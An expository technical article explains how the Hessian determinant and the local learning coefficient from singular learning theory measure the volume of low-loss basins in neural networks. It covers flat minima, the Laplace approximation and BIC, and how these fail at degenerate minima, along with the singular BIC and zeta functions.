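# The Learning Coefficient and the Hessian Determinant as Measures of Basin Volume

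## Low-loss regions and how the Hessian measures their size

The learning coefficient and the determinant of the Hessian are both related to the size of the region around a minimum of a neural network's loss in which the loss stays low. Researchers use them to explain why some trained networks do well on new data while others that fit the training examples equally well do not. The determinant comes from multivariable calculus, and the learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions.

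### Parameters, losses and minima

A neural network computes a function that depends on d adjustable parameters, which form a point w in a d-dimensional space, where d may range from a few dozen to many billions. The loss measures how badly the network's predictions fit the data. The training loss L_n(w) is its average over the n training examples, and the population loss L(w) is its expected value over the distribution from which those examples come. Training lowers L_n. Practitioners cannot compute L exactly, so they estimate it on held-out test data. A network generalizes well if its population loss is not much higher than its training loss.

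A minimum is a parameter w* such that no nearby parameter has lower loss. The excess loss K(w) is L(w) − L(w*). For a tolerance ε, the low-loss volume V(ε) is the volume of the set of parameters near w* with excess loss at most ε. Flat-minimum studies usually apply these definitions to the training loss, because that is the loss they can evaluate.

The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w*. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues h_1, …, h_d are the curvatures along them. A large h_i means the loss climbs steeply along the i-th eigenvector.

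### Why volume might matter for generalization

One argument linking volume to generalization is based on description length. Locating a region of volume V inside a search space of volume V₀ takes log₂(V₀/V) bits, one for each halving of the space, so a larger region needs a shorter description. According to the minimum description length principle, a model that fits the data and has a short description tends to generalize better.

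For neural networks, *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error is small and the network computes almost the same function throughout. It measured the region with a box around the trained weights, whose sides show how far each weight can move before the outputs change noticeably. The number of bits needed to write the weights down is, up to a constant, minus the sum of the logarithms of the box's half-sides. The training algorithm added this number to the training error as a penalty. On a noisy classification task with 200 training points, ten networks trained this way had error rates within 0.25 percentage points of the lowest achievable, while ten conventionally trained networks were 1.10 to 1.37 points above it.

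The other argument is Bayesian. A prior φ(w) is a probability distribution over parameters before any data arrive. If the loss is an average negative log-likelihood, as it usually is, the data have probability exp(−nL_n(w)) under parameter w. The posterior, the distribution after the data arrive, is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)). The integral of this product over all w is the evidence, or marginal likelihood. A region's share of the posterior is the integral over that region divided by the evidence. If two regions have the same low loss and similar prior density, their shares are proportional to their volumes.

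The Hessian enters when one approximates the integral near a minimum. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), Smith and Le wrote minus the log evidence as approximately

C(w₀) + ½ Σ ln(h_i/α),

where C is the summed training loss plus the penalty from a Gaussian prior, w₀ is its minimum, the h_i are here the curvatures of C, and α is the precision of the prior. The sum is the logarithm of the Hessian determinant, measured against the prior. It penalizes minima that occupy a small fraction of the prior's volume.

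Smith and Le tested the idea on logistic regression with 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. With random labels, the weakly regularized model memorized the training set but had far lower evidence than a model that guesses. With the true labels, a moderately regularized model had higher evidence than guessing, and the evidence peaked at the regularization strength that minimized the test loss. Logistic regression is a favorable case because its loss is convex and the prior adds curvature in every direction, so no eigenvalue of the Hessian can be zero. For deep networks, Smith and Le could not compute the evidence and relied on qualitative agreement.

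Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) brought flatness back to the centre of deep learning research with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks twice, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was similar in most cases, but test accuracy was lower with large batches on all six, by more than five points on one (57.8% against 63.1%). They measured sharpness by searching for the highest loss in a small box around each solution, and found that the large-batch solutions were usually one to two orders of magnitude sharper.

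That paper is now mostly of historical interest, and its causal claim has been challenged. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later experiments that traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training and closed it by adjusting that number. But one observation from Keskar and colleagues is still relevant here: around the sharp solutions, the loss rose steeply only in a small subspace, about 5% of the dimensions in their example, and was relatively flat in most other directions.

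In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) separate two hypotheses that the early papers did not distinguish. The flat minima hypothesis is that flat minima generalize better, and the volume hypothesis is that gradient descent tends to find minima of large volume. They trained image classifiers on large datasets, then measured the volume around those solutions in the loss landscape of a small dataset. These networks occupied much smaller regions than networks trained on the small dataset alone, but generalized far better. So volume may explain which minimum training reaches without reliably indicating how well that minimum generalizes.

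The volume hypothesis has more than one form. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko asked whether most of the parameter volume with zero training error also has low test error, which concerns all solutions together rather than one basin. They estimated these volumes for networks with binary weights, using training sets of 30, 300 or 600 images. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This may explain why earlier experiments disagreed, since those unfavourable to the hypothesis used at most 32 examples.

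### The volume of a quadratic basin

If every eigenvalue of H is positive, calculus gives V(ε) directly. At a minimum the gradient vanishes, so the first term of the Taylor expansion that remains is the quadratic one. With the origin moved to w*,

K(w) ≈ ½ wᵀHw.

Now use the eigenvectors as coordinate axes and write u_i for the coordinate along the i-th one. The cross terms drop out and

K = ½ (h_1u_1² + … + h_du_d²).

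The parameters with K ≤ ε form an ellipsoid. Walking from the centre along axis i, one reaches the boundary when ½h_iu_i² = ε, that is, at distance √(2ε/h_i). These distances are the semi-axes. An ellipsoid is a unit ball stretched by its semi-axes, so its volume is the volume ω_d of the d-dimensional unit ball times their product:

V(ε) = ω_d (2ε)^(d/2) / √det H,

because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues.

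When d = 2 and the eigenvalues are 1 and 4, the region is an ellipse with semi-axes √(2ε) and √(ε/2). Their product is ε, so the area is πε. The formula gives the same area, π · 2ε / 2, since ω_2 = π and √det H = 2.

The exponent d/2 in the formula depends only on the number of parameters, so it is the same for every non-degenerate minimum (one with no zero eigenvalues) of a given network. The remaining factor contains the determinant and does not depend on ε. On a plot of log V against log ε, each such minimum therefore gives a straight line of slope d/2, with its height set by the determinant. The lines for two minima of the same network are parallel, so the ratio of their volumes does not change with the tolerance ε, as long as ε is small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold.

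Halving ε adds d/2 bits to the negative log volume at any non-degenerate minimum, while doubling a single curvature adds half a bit, regardless of ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, conclude that d/2 is a valid measure of complexity in this setting but does not distinguish between minima. Only the constant factor in the volume does, so its logarithm is sometimes used as a complexity measure.

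In high dimensions, the constant can have a large effect on a basin's volume, since doubling the basin's width in all d dimensions multiplies its volume by 2^d. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that a random draw from the initialization distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model, lands in the region around the trained model where the outputs stay nearly the same. They put it at about one in 10 to the power 360 million, or roughly 1.2 billion bits. Their method tends to underestimate volumes, so the true chance may be larger. Volumes can also differ enormously between basins.

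### Other summaries of curvature

Much of the literature on flatness uses the Hessian's top eigenvalue, trace or rank instead of its determinant. The top eigenvalue is the largest curvature in any direction. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and, as *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (2023) points out, measures average curvature over random directions. The rank is the number of non-zero eigenvalues. Since numerical eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) gives a more practical measure, the number of eigenvalues above a chosen threshold.

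None of these is interchangeable with volume, as four quadratic basins in two dimensions show.

| Eigenvalues | Top eigenvalue | Trace | Determinant | Area with K ≤ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | πε |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | πε |
| 0.1 and 4.9 | 4.9 | 5 | 0.49 | about 2.9πε |
| 0.01 and 4 | 4 | 4.01 | 0.04 | 10πε |

The basins with eigenvalues (1, 4) and (2, 2) have the same area, though the first has twice the top eigenvalue. The basin with eigenvalues (0.1, 4.9) has the largest top eigenvalue of the four, but nearly three times the area of either of those. Replacing the 1 in (1, 4) with 0.01 leaves the top eigenvalue unchanged and lowers the trace by a fifth, but increases the area tenfold. Small eigenvalues barely affect the trace or the top eigenvalue, but multiplying a small eigenvalue by a given factor changes the determinant as much as multiplying a large one by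 that factor. The rank is 2 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the basins.

The choice among these summaries depends partly on computation, since the trace can be estimated with little of it even for large networks. Sources also disagree about which summary matters most. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) treats the top eigenvalue as more important for generalization than the trace. The online primer *Hessian and Basin volume* instead treats volume as the quantity of interest, and says the trace is probably a poor proxy for the determinant because it underweights small eigenvalues, which by the same reasoning makes the top eigenvalue an even worse proxy.

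Training methods also differ in which measure of the Hessian they reduce. Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* that minimizing the worst loss in a small ball around the parameters favours a low top eigenvalue, whereas minimizing the average loss under small random perturbations favours a low trace. They also propose a method that targets the determinant, or more precisely the product of the non-zero eigenvalues.

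Hessian statistics have a mixed record as predictors of generalization. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired the Hessian's trace and top eigenvalue, each rescaled by the size of the weights, with several measures of model complexity, such as the norm of the network's outputs. Suitable pairs predicted the generalization gap well in many settings. But the choice between trace and top eigenvalue typically mattered much less than the size of the perturbation, and versions computed from finite steps often did far better than those computed from the Hessian at the point itself. They did not test the determinant as a sharpness measure, so the result does not settle whether volume would have done better.

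The view that Hessian quantities of this kind measure what matters about a minimum is the curvature-based account.

### When an eigenvalue is zero

The volume formula requires every h_i to be positive. If one of them is zero, the determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume, whatever the other eigenvalues are. According to *Hessian and Basin volume*, the condition that all eigenvalues are positive and non-trivial basically never holds for deep networks. A minimum with at least one zero eigenvalue is called degenerate.

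Singular learning theory also uses low-loss volume, but doesn't assume that its exponent is d/2. It replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which can differ from one minimum to another. On the degeneracy-based account, this exponent is what matters about a minimum. Lau and colleagues describe the local learning coefficient as a "singularity-aware version of basin broadness measures", which sounds like an extension of flatness but leaves open how the two accounts relate.

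The learning coefficient could relate to flatness in three ways. It may generalize flatness, in which case the quadratic formula is a special case of a broader volume law and the determinant is part of that law's constant. It may contradict flatness, in which case some pairs of minima would rank differently by curvature than by degeneracy, and theory or experiment would have to show which ranking predicts how networks behave. Or it may measure the same thing as flatness, if the two quantities are so closely correlated on real networks that measuring λ adds no information beyond the Hessian.

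## Why the Laplace approximation fails at degenerate minima

The Laplace approximation to the Bayesian evidence integrates over the same quadratic basin as the volume formula, so it also fails when the curvature in any direction is zero. A modified determinant fixes the approximation at some degenerate minima, but at others the evidence depends on the amount of data in a way that no determinant can reproduce.

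### The Laplace formula and the BIC

In symbols, the evidence is

Z_n = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) dw,

and minus its logarithm is the free energy F_n. Suppose L_n has a single minimum ŵ. When n is large, exp(−nL_n(w)) is negligible except close to ŵ. The Laplace approximation therefore treats the prior density as a constant, φ(ŵ), and replaces the loss by its second-order expansion:

nL_n(w) ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ).

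Along the eigenvectors of H the integral splits into d one-dimensional Gaussian integrals. The one along axis i equals √(2π/(nh_i)). Multiplying them together and taking logarithms gives

log Z_n ≈ −nL_n(ŵ) − (d/2) log n − ½ log det H + (d/2) log 2π + log φ(ŵ).

The first term measures fit. The next two also appear in log V(ε) for a quadratic basin when ε = 1/n, so the log evidence is, up to constants, the fit plus the log volume at tolerance 1/n. *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models* (Robert and Rousseau, 2016) uses this link to define an effective dimension as the rate, per unit of log n, at which the prior probability of being within Kullback–Leibler divergence 1/n of the truth shrinks. This divergence equals the excess loss when the model contains the true distribution. For a non-degenerate minimum, the rate is d/2.

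If d stays fixed while n grows, the last three terms of the Laplace formula stay bounded. Dropping them leaves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978:

BIC = −nL_n(ŵ) − (d/2) log n.

Statisticians compare models by this score, often after multiplying it by −2. It requires the best fit and the number of parameters, but no Hessian or prior.

*A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) states that the derivation of the Laplace approximation requires the integrand to be negligible away from the maximum likelihood estimate, and the log-likelihood near that estimate to be close to a quadratic that curves downward in every direction. According to *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019), the conditions that fail most often in practice are that the estimate lies in the interior of the parameter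 space and that the Fisher information matrix is invertible. At any parameter that reproduces the true distribution, the Fisher information matrix equals the Hessian of the population loss, so it is not invertible if that parameter is a degenerate minimum.

Several isolated peaks are a milder problem than degeneracy. Swapping two hidden units and their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer with k units has k! equivalent arrangements. If each gives a separate non-degenerate peak, the evidence is k! times the contribution of one peak. For ten units, this adds log(10!), or about 15.1 nats (units of natural logarithm), to the log evidence, regardless of n.

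### Valleys with quadratic walls

Take two parameters u and v with excess loss K = ½hu², so that v has no effect, and let v range over an interval of length ℓ. The minima form a straight valley. The integral of exp(−nK) is ℓ√(2π/(nh)), and its logarithm is

−½ log n − ½ log h + log ℓ + ½ log 2π.

There are two parameters, but the coefficient of log n is ½ because only one direction is curved. The same calculation works for a smooth curved valley if the Hessian has the same number r of non-zero eigenvalues at every point of the valley. We first integrate across the valley, which gives (2π/n)^(r/2) divided by the square root of the pseudo-determinant, the product of the non-zero eigenvalues. We then integrate this along the valley, weighted by the prior.

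The corrected approximation replaces d with r and the determinant with the pseudo-determinant, and it adds an integral along the valley. The integral is needed because the pseudo-determinant at one point doesn't measure the valley's length or how steep its walls are elsewhere.

*Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) uses a linear network with two weights as its simplest example. The network computes w₂w₁x, and for inputs of unit variance its excess loss is ½(w₁w₂ − c)², where c is the best slope. For c ≠ 0 the minima form the hyperbola w₁w₂ = c. At each minimum, one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero and the other is w₁² + w₂², which grows without limit along the arms of the hyperbola. The logarithm of the pseudo-determinant therefore varies along the hyperbola, even though all the minima compute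 the same function and so generalize identically.

### Quartic minima and crossing valleys

The valley repair works only if the loss grows quadratically in every direction in which it grows at all. The simplest counterexample is the one-parameter loss K(w) = w⁴. Its minimum at w = 0 is isolated, but its second derivative, 12w², is zero there.

Ignore sampling noise and treat the prior as constant near the minimum. Substituting w = n^(−1/4)s gives

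∫ exp(−nw⁴) dw = n^(−1/4) ∫ exp(−s⁴) ds = 2Γ(5/4) n^(−1/4),

where Γ is the gamma function and 2Γ(5/4) is about 1.81. The true penalty is therefore ¼ log n plus a constant. BIC counts one parameter and gives ½ log n.

Another common fix is damping, which adds the prior's curvature to the Hessian to keep it invertible. With a Gaussian prior of precision α, the function to expand is nw⁴ + ½αw², and its second derivative at zero is α for every n. Smith and Le's formula measures each curvature relative to the prior's, so the penalty is ½ ln(α/α) = 0. Discarding the zero eigenvalue instead also gives a penalty that doesn't depend on n.

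| Penalty that grows with n, in nats | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, ¼ log n | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| BIC, ½ log n | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Hessian damped by the prior | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ignoring constants, at n = 10,000 BIC makes the evidence ten times too small and damping makes it ten times too large. Damping treats the degenerate direction as if the data did not constrain it at all, but the posterior has narrowed along it to a width of roughly n^(−1/4) = 0.1. Choosing a different determinant of H would not help, because any determinant of H at the minimum is a fixed number and can only shift the log evidence by a constant, while the error is in the coefficient of log n.

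Crossing valleys cause a different failure. If c = 0 in the two-weight network, the hyperbola becomes the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Dropping the factor ½ gives K = w₁²w₂², considered here on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. At a distance a from the origin along the w₁ axis, the valley walls are quadratic with curvature 2a², and integrating across the valley gives about √(π/n)/a. The valley repair then requires integrating 1/a along the axis, and this integral diverges at a = 0.

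The true evidence is finite because the square limits how wide the valley can get. The valley fills the square within about 1/√n of the origin, and stopping the integral there gives √(π/n) log n to leading order. The penalty is ½ log n − log log n, which is 2.4 nats at n = 10,000, compared with 9.2 from BIC with its two parameters. The Hessian is the zero matrix at the crossing point, so a damped Hessian again gives zero.

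In Watanabe's general formula the penalty is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. The quartic minimum has λ = ¼ and m = 1, and the crossing has λ = ½ and m = 2. The formula corrects the terms of the Laplace approximation that grow with n, but leaves a bounded remainder unspecified. Drton and Plummer write that this remainder is generally very difficult to estimate, and that they know of no successful higher-order approximation in statistically relevant singular settings. So the learning coefficient λ replaces d/2, but there is no general replacement for the ½ log det H that the remainder contains at a non-degenerate minimum.

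### How deep learning research handled zero eigenvalues

Smith and Le interpreted the determinant term as a fraction of the prior's volume. A fraction cannot exceed one, so they proposed that away from minima the sum should include only eigenvalues at least as large as the prior's precision. In a straight flat valley, this rule gives the right dependence on n, because only the prior limits the valley's length and flat directions therefore contribute nothing to that dependence. At a quartic minimum, the rule gives the zero shown in the table.

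Zhang and colleagues considered a limit in which the number of parameters, d, grows in proportion to the number of examples. The log determinant of the Hessian, which is the sum of the logs of the d curvatures h_i, is then as large as the total training loss, so they couldn't drop it as BIC does. They defined the entropy of a minimum as −(1/2d) Σ log h_i and compared it to entropy in physics, with the ratio of parameters to examples as the temperature. When examples are scarce, a wide minimum can have more posterior weight than a deeper, narrower one.

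This definition assumes non-zero eigenvalues, and they acknowledged that overparameterized networks violate the assumption. Their test network had 1,320 parameters and learned to separate airplanes from automobiles using 500 small images. About 10% of the computed eigenvalues were slightly negative, and many positive ones were close to zero. They took the most negative eigenvalue as a measure of numerical error and ignored every eigenvalue below its magnitude. Over 50 training runs, all with zero training error, higher entropy correlated with lower test error.

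That correlation is weaker evidence for volume than it appears. Ignoring an eigenvalue removes its logarithm from the sum, which is the same as setting the eigenvalue to 1. The cutoff also depends on the numerical error in each run, so the calculation can keep different numbers of eigenvalues for two similar minima and give them different entropies.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a linear network with 77 weights trained on five examples, where they knew that exactly five eigenvalues were non-zero. Entropy again correlated with test error, but the correlation weakened when the two layers started with very unequal weights. They traced this to the size of the weights. Solutions with small weights generalize better in this network, and these solutions have high entropy when training is balanced. In their conclusion, they called for "a more nuanced metric" for flat minima with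 singular Hessians.

Lau and colleagues criticize both papers for relying on the Laplace approximation, and note that log det H is ill-defined for neural networks. They also quote Smith and Le's remark that one must account for "degeneracy" when computing the evidence, and fault Smith and Le for not treating it as a major limitation. But Smith and Le use the word there to refer to the permuted copies of a minimum, which only multiply the evidence by a constant. The objection to the Laplace approximation still holds, because Smith and Le's formula does not correctly treat quartic or crossing directions.

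Even according to this criticism, the Laplace result remains valid for "a very benign type of degeneracy." Isolated permuted copies fit this description, and only the constant in the formula changes. Smooth valleys with quadratic walls fit it only if the formula is changed as described above, because the original would still contain (d/2) log n.

The forum post *Hessian and Basin volume* proposes a more explicit form of damping, which adds the same constant to every eigenvalue before taking the determinant. One part of the constant is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that gives every direction some curvature. The other part depends on the scale of the initialization distribution, on the reasoning that volume far outside the region where training starts should hardly count.

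A commenter suggested discarding the zero eigenvalues instead, giving the loss x₁² + x₂² in three dimensions as an example. The reply was that the basin is infinitely long in the x₃ direction, and dropping that direction replaces the infinite length with a length of 1 in arbitrary units. This is correct for a single flat valley, because the volume must include some length along the valley, and the initialization scale is a reasonable choice. The discussion also includes a version of the valley repair, which multiplies the valley's cross-section by the distance one can move along it before the network's behaviour changes.

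But adding a constant does not correct the exponent, and the direction of the error depends on how the constant scales. In the forum's formula, the constant is fixed while the loss threshold T varies, so the volume is proportional to T^(d/2). For K = w⁴, the true volume is 2T^(1/4), but the formula gives a multiple of T^(1/2), the same exponent as BIC. In Smith and Le's formula, the prior stays fixed while the curvature of the summed loss grows with n, so the same minimum has no penalty. Both formulas can be useful for comparing basins at one chosen tolerance, but not for determining how the comparison changes as n grows.

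### A regression model where only the parameter count fails

*Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) tests the valley case in a model whose evidence has a closed form. The model predicts y = xᵀBθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ has d entries and a Gaussian prior. The fixed matrix B has rank r, so when r < d, θ can move in d − r independent directions without changing any prediction.

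Write A for the n × d matrix that maps θ to the n predictions, S for AᵀA, and ρ for the ratio of the prior variance to the noise variance. Apart from the fit, the exact log evidence contains the term

−½ log det(I + ρS).

As n grows, r eigenvalues of S grow in proportion to n and the other d − r are zero. Each growing eigenvalue contributes −½ log n and each zero eigenvalue contributes −½ log 1 = 0. The true penalty is (r/2) log n, so λ = r/2. BIC subtracts (d/2) log n, and therefore

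BIC − log Z_n = −((d − r)/2) log n + bounded terms.

This difference has a plus sign in the paper's Proposition 3, but subtracting the two expansions in the proof gives a minus sign. The measurements also show a minus sign. Rao fixed d at 6, generated data for sample sizes that doubled from 50, and fitted the slope of the error against log n for each rank.

| Rank r | Predicted slope, −(6 − r)/2 | Measured slope with BIC | Measured slope with λ = r/2 |
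|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The agreement is close, but only BIC fails here, although Rao describes the result as a failure of "Laplace/BIC". With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the log posterior is exactly quadratic, and the prior makes its Hessian invertible. The full Laplace formula, which includes the prior's curvature, is therefore exact at every n and every rank. BIC fails because the step from Laplace to BIC assumes that all d eigenvalues of the Hessian grow with n.

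A second experiment compared two ways of writing the same three-dimensional subspace, one with three columns and one with six. The exact log evidences were almost equal, at −297.53 and −297.76. BIC gave −293.80 and −301.75, a gap of about 8 nats, even though the extra columns don't change the subspace. Using λ = 3/2 for both removed the gap, giving −293.80 in each case. That value is still almost 4 nats above the exact log evidence because both criteria omit the bounded terms. At this sample size, the effect of these terms is comparable to that of correcting the exponent.

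### The singular BIC

BIC can be repaired in Rao's model by replacing the number of parameters with r, the dimension of the set of distributions. This is common practice for singular models, but Drton and Plummer show that it isn't enough in general. They took a mixture of two normal distributions with unit variance, whose three parameters are the two means and the mixing weight. For data from a mixture with means −2 and 2, twice the log evidence (relative to the true likelihood) had a slope of −2.98 against log n, close to the −3 that BIC predicts. For data from a single standard normal, the slope was −1.62. The theoretical value in that case is −1.5, which corresponds to λ = 3/4 instead of 3/2.

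The two simulations used the same model, dimension and prior, and differed only in the data-generating distribution. A single normal can be written as a mixture in many ways. The two means can coincide with any mixing weight, or one component can have weight zero and any mean, and these sets of parameters intersect.

Reduced-rank regression behaves the same way. With five responses, three predictors and a model that allows ranks up to 3, the dimension is 15 and BIC uses 15/2. The learning coefficient is 15/2 only if the true rank is 3, and it falls to 13/2, 11/2 and 9/2 for true ranks 2, 1 and 0. BIC therefore over-penalizes models that are larger than necessary but still correct, which helps explain why it tends to select ranks that are too low.

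Replacing d/2 with λ is circular, because λ depends on the true distribution, which model selection is meant to help us learn about. Estimating the distribution and using the estimate's λ does not work either, because λ jumps when the true distribution moves onto a smaller model, and an estimate from finite data almost never lies exactly on one.

Drton and Plummer's singular BIC averages over the possibilities. For nested models, let λ_ij and m_ij be the learning coefficient and multiplicity of model i when the truth is a typical member of its submodel j. Each pair gives an approximate evidence

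L_ij = (maximum likelihood of model i) × (log n)^(m_ij − 1) / n^(λ_ij).

The criterion approximates the evidence of model i by an average of L_ij over all submodels j, including i itself, weighted by how well the data support each submodel. With equal prior probabilities for the models, the approximations x_i satisfy

x_i = Σ_j L_ij x_j / Σ_j x_j.

The unknown x_i appears on both sides, but we can solve the equations in order of model size, starting with the smallest. The average for the smallest model includes only that model, so its x is the exponential of its ordinary BIC. Each larger model then gives a quadratic equation with exactly one positive root. The logarithm of x_i is the singular BIC.

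Suppose, for example, that n = 100 and that a single normal with unknown mean fits the data as well as a mixture of two. Divide everything by the common maximum likelihood. The smaller model has x₁ = 100^(−1/2) = 0.1. For the mixture, L₂₁ = 100^(−3/4) ≈ 0.032 and L₂₂ = 100^(−3/2) = 0.001. The equation for the mixture is

x₂² + (0.1 − 0.001)x₂ − 0.032 × 0.1 = 0,

with positive root x₂ ≈ 0.025. The penalty is 3.7 nats, near the 3.5 that λ = ¾ would give and well below BIC's 6.9. If the data clearly required two components, the weight on the smaller model would vanish and the penalty would return to 6.9.

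The singular BIC equals the ordinary BIC for regular models, and its penalty is never larger. Under conditions on the likelihood ratios and learning coefficients, Drton and Plummer prove that it differs from the log evidence only by bounded terms. Mattei compared the two criteria for choosing the rank of a regression on three real data sets. Mean squared test error was 8.67 with either criterion on the first data set. The singular BIC gave lower error on the other two, with 9.79 against 10.5 on the second and 14.7 against 16.5 on the third. A regression with no rank restriction had an error of 14.9 on the third, which was also lower than the error with ordinary BIC.

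Robert and Rousseau object that the method needs λ and m in advance, which limits it to models that mathematicians have already analysed and removes much of BIC's convenience. They ask why one shouldn't compute the evidence directly. Drton and Plummer partly relax the requirement by allowing bounds instead of exact coefficients. But a large trained network usually has no short list of nested submodels with known coefficients, and computing its evidence directly is infeasible. Applying the theory to such a network requires a coefficient for a single minimum, defined by the geometry of the loss around it.

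## The learning coefficient as a volume exponent

At a single minimum w*, the learning coefficient is the power at which the low-loss volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Measure the low-loss volume V(ε) within a ball around w* in which no parameter has lower loss than w*. Suppose that the excess loss K is analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point, and that it is not zero throughout the ball. Then there are a positive rational number λ, a positive integer m and a constant c > 0 such that, as ε goes to 0,

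V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of w*, and m is its multiplicity. Watanabe discovered this law for whole parameter spaces, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of one minimum. If m = 1, the logarithmic factor equals 1 and the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the law with K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1. The parameters with K ≤ ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = ½. For K = w⁴, the length is V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 for w² and 0.2 for w⁴. At a non-degenerate minimum in d dimensions, the ellipsoid formula gives λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the determinant of the Hessian affects only c.

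When m = 1, halving a small tolerance adds λ bits, rather than d/2, to the description of the low-loss region. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the same law to rounding a network's weights. For a fixed loss tolerance, the bits needed per weight grow linearly with λ.

When two minima have different λ, the ratio of their volumes changes with ε, unlike the ratio for two non-degenerate basins. If one minimum has λ = 10 and another has λ = 12, both with m = 1, the ratio of the first volume to the second grows by a factor of 10,000 each time ε falls by a factor of 100. The constants still affect which volume is larger at a given tolerance. If c is 10¹² times larger at the second minimum, the first has the larger volume only when ε is below 10⁻⁶.

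### From volume to free energy

We can see how λ enters the free energy F_n by ignoring sampling noise for now, so that L_n(w) − L_n(w*) equals K(w), and treating the prior density φ as constant near w*. We then need to evaluate the integral of exp(−nK(w)). This function is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above 1/n, so its integral is roughly V(1/n), as it was for a quadratic basin.

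The scale 1/n is also the smallest difference in loss that n examples can detect. On average, their log-likelihood is higher at w* than at w by nK(w). If the model contains the true distribution and K(w) is small, this difference has a standard deviation of about √(2nK(w)). At K = 100/n the difference averages 100 nats with a standard deviation of 14, so w clearly fits the data worse than w*. At K = 1/n it averages 1 nat with a standard deviation of 1.4, so w may well fit the data better.

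To make the estimate precise, group the parameters by their excess loss and integrate by parts:

∫ exp(−nK(w)) dw = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) V(t/n) dt.

For large n, log t is negligible beside log n, so the volume law gives V(t/n) ≈ c t^λ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). The integral of e^(−t) t^λ is Γ(λ + 1), and therefore

∫ exp(−nK(w)) dw ≈ c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

Setting c = 2 and λ = ¼ gives 2Γ(5/4) n^(−1/4), the value found earlier for the quartic minimum. Taking the negative logarithm turns the exponent −λ of n into the coefficient λ of log n.

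Watanabe's free-energy formula extends the result to noisy data. In the form given by *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), it is

F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

where O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. Noise affects only this remainder because the parameters that dominate the integral have K near 1/n, where the fluctuations amount to about one nat however large n is. For one minimum, the same formula applies to the integral over a small region around it. According to *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the analysis also covers losses that are not log-likelihoods.

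### Computing λ from a zeta function

Volumes of low-loss regions are rarely easy to calculate directly, so mathematicians usually obtain λ from a zeta function,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^(−z) dw,

with the integral taken over the ball around w*. For z > 0 the integrand is infinite at the minima. If there is a lot of volume near them, even a small z makes the integral diverge. When V(ε) = cε^λ up to some tolerance ε₀, the contribution from that region is

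∫₀^(ε₀) ε^(−z) cλε^(λ−1) dε = cλ ε₀^(λ−z) / (λ − z),

which is finite for z < λ and has a pole at z = λ. In general, λ is the smallest pole of ζ and m is the order of that pole. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT.

The poles are easy to find when K is a product of even powers, as Zwiernik (2010) shows in *An Asymptotic Approximation of the Marginal Likelihood for General Markov Models*. Suppose that in coordinates u_1, …, u_d

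K = u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

and that the volume element is |u_1|^(q_1) ⋯ |u_d|^(q_d) du_1 ⋯ du_d. (The literature usually writes h_j for q_j, but here h_i denotes a curvature.) The zeta function then splits into one-dimensional integrals. Up to a constant, each is

∫₀¹ u^(q−2kz) du = 1/(q + 1 − 2kz),

with a pole at z = (q + 1)/(2k). Hence λ is the smallest of the ratios (q_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates whose ratio equals that minimum.

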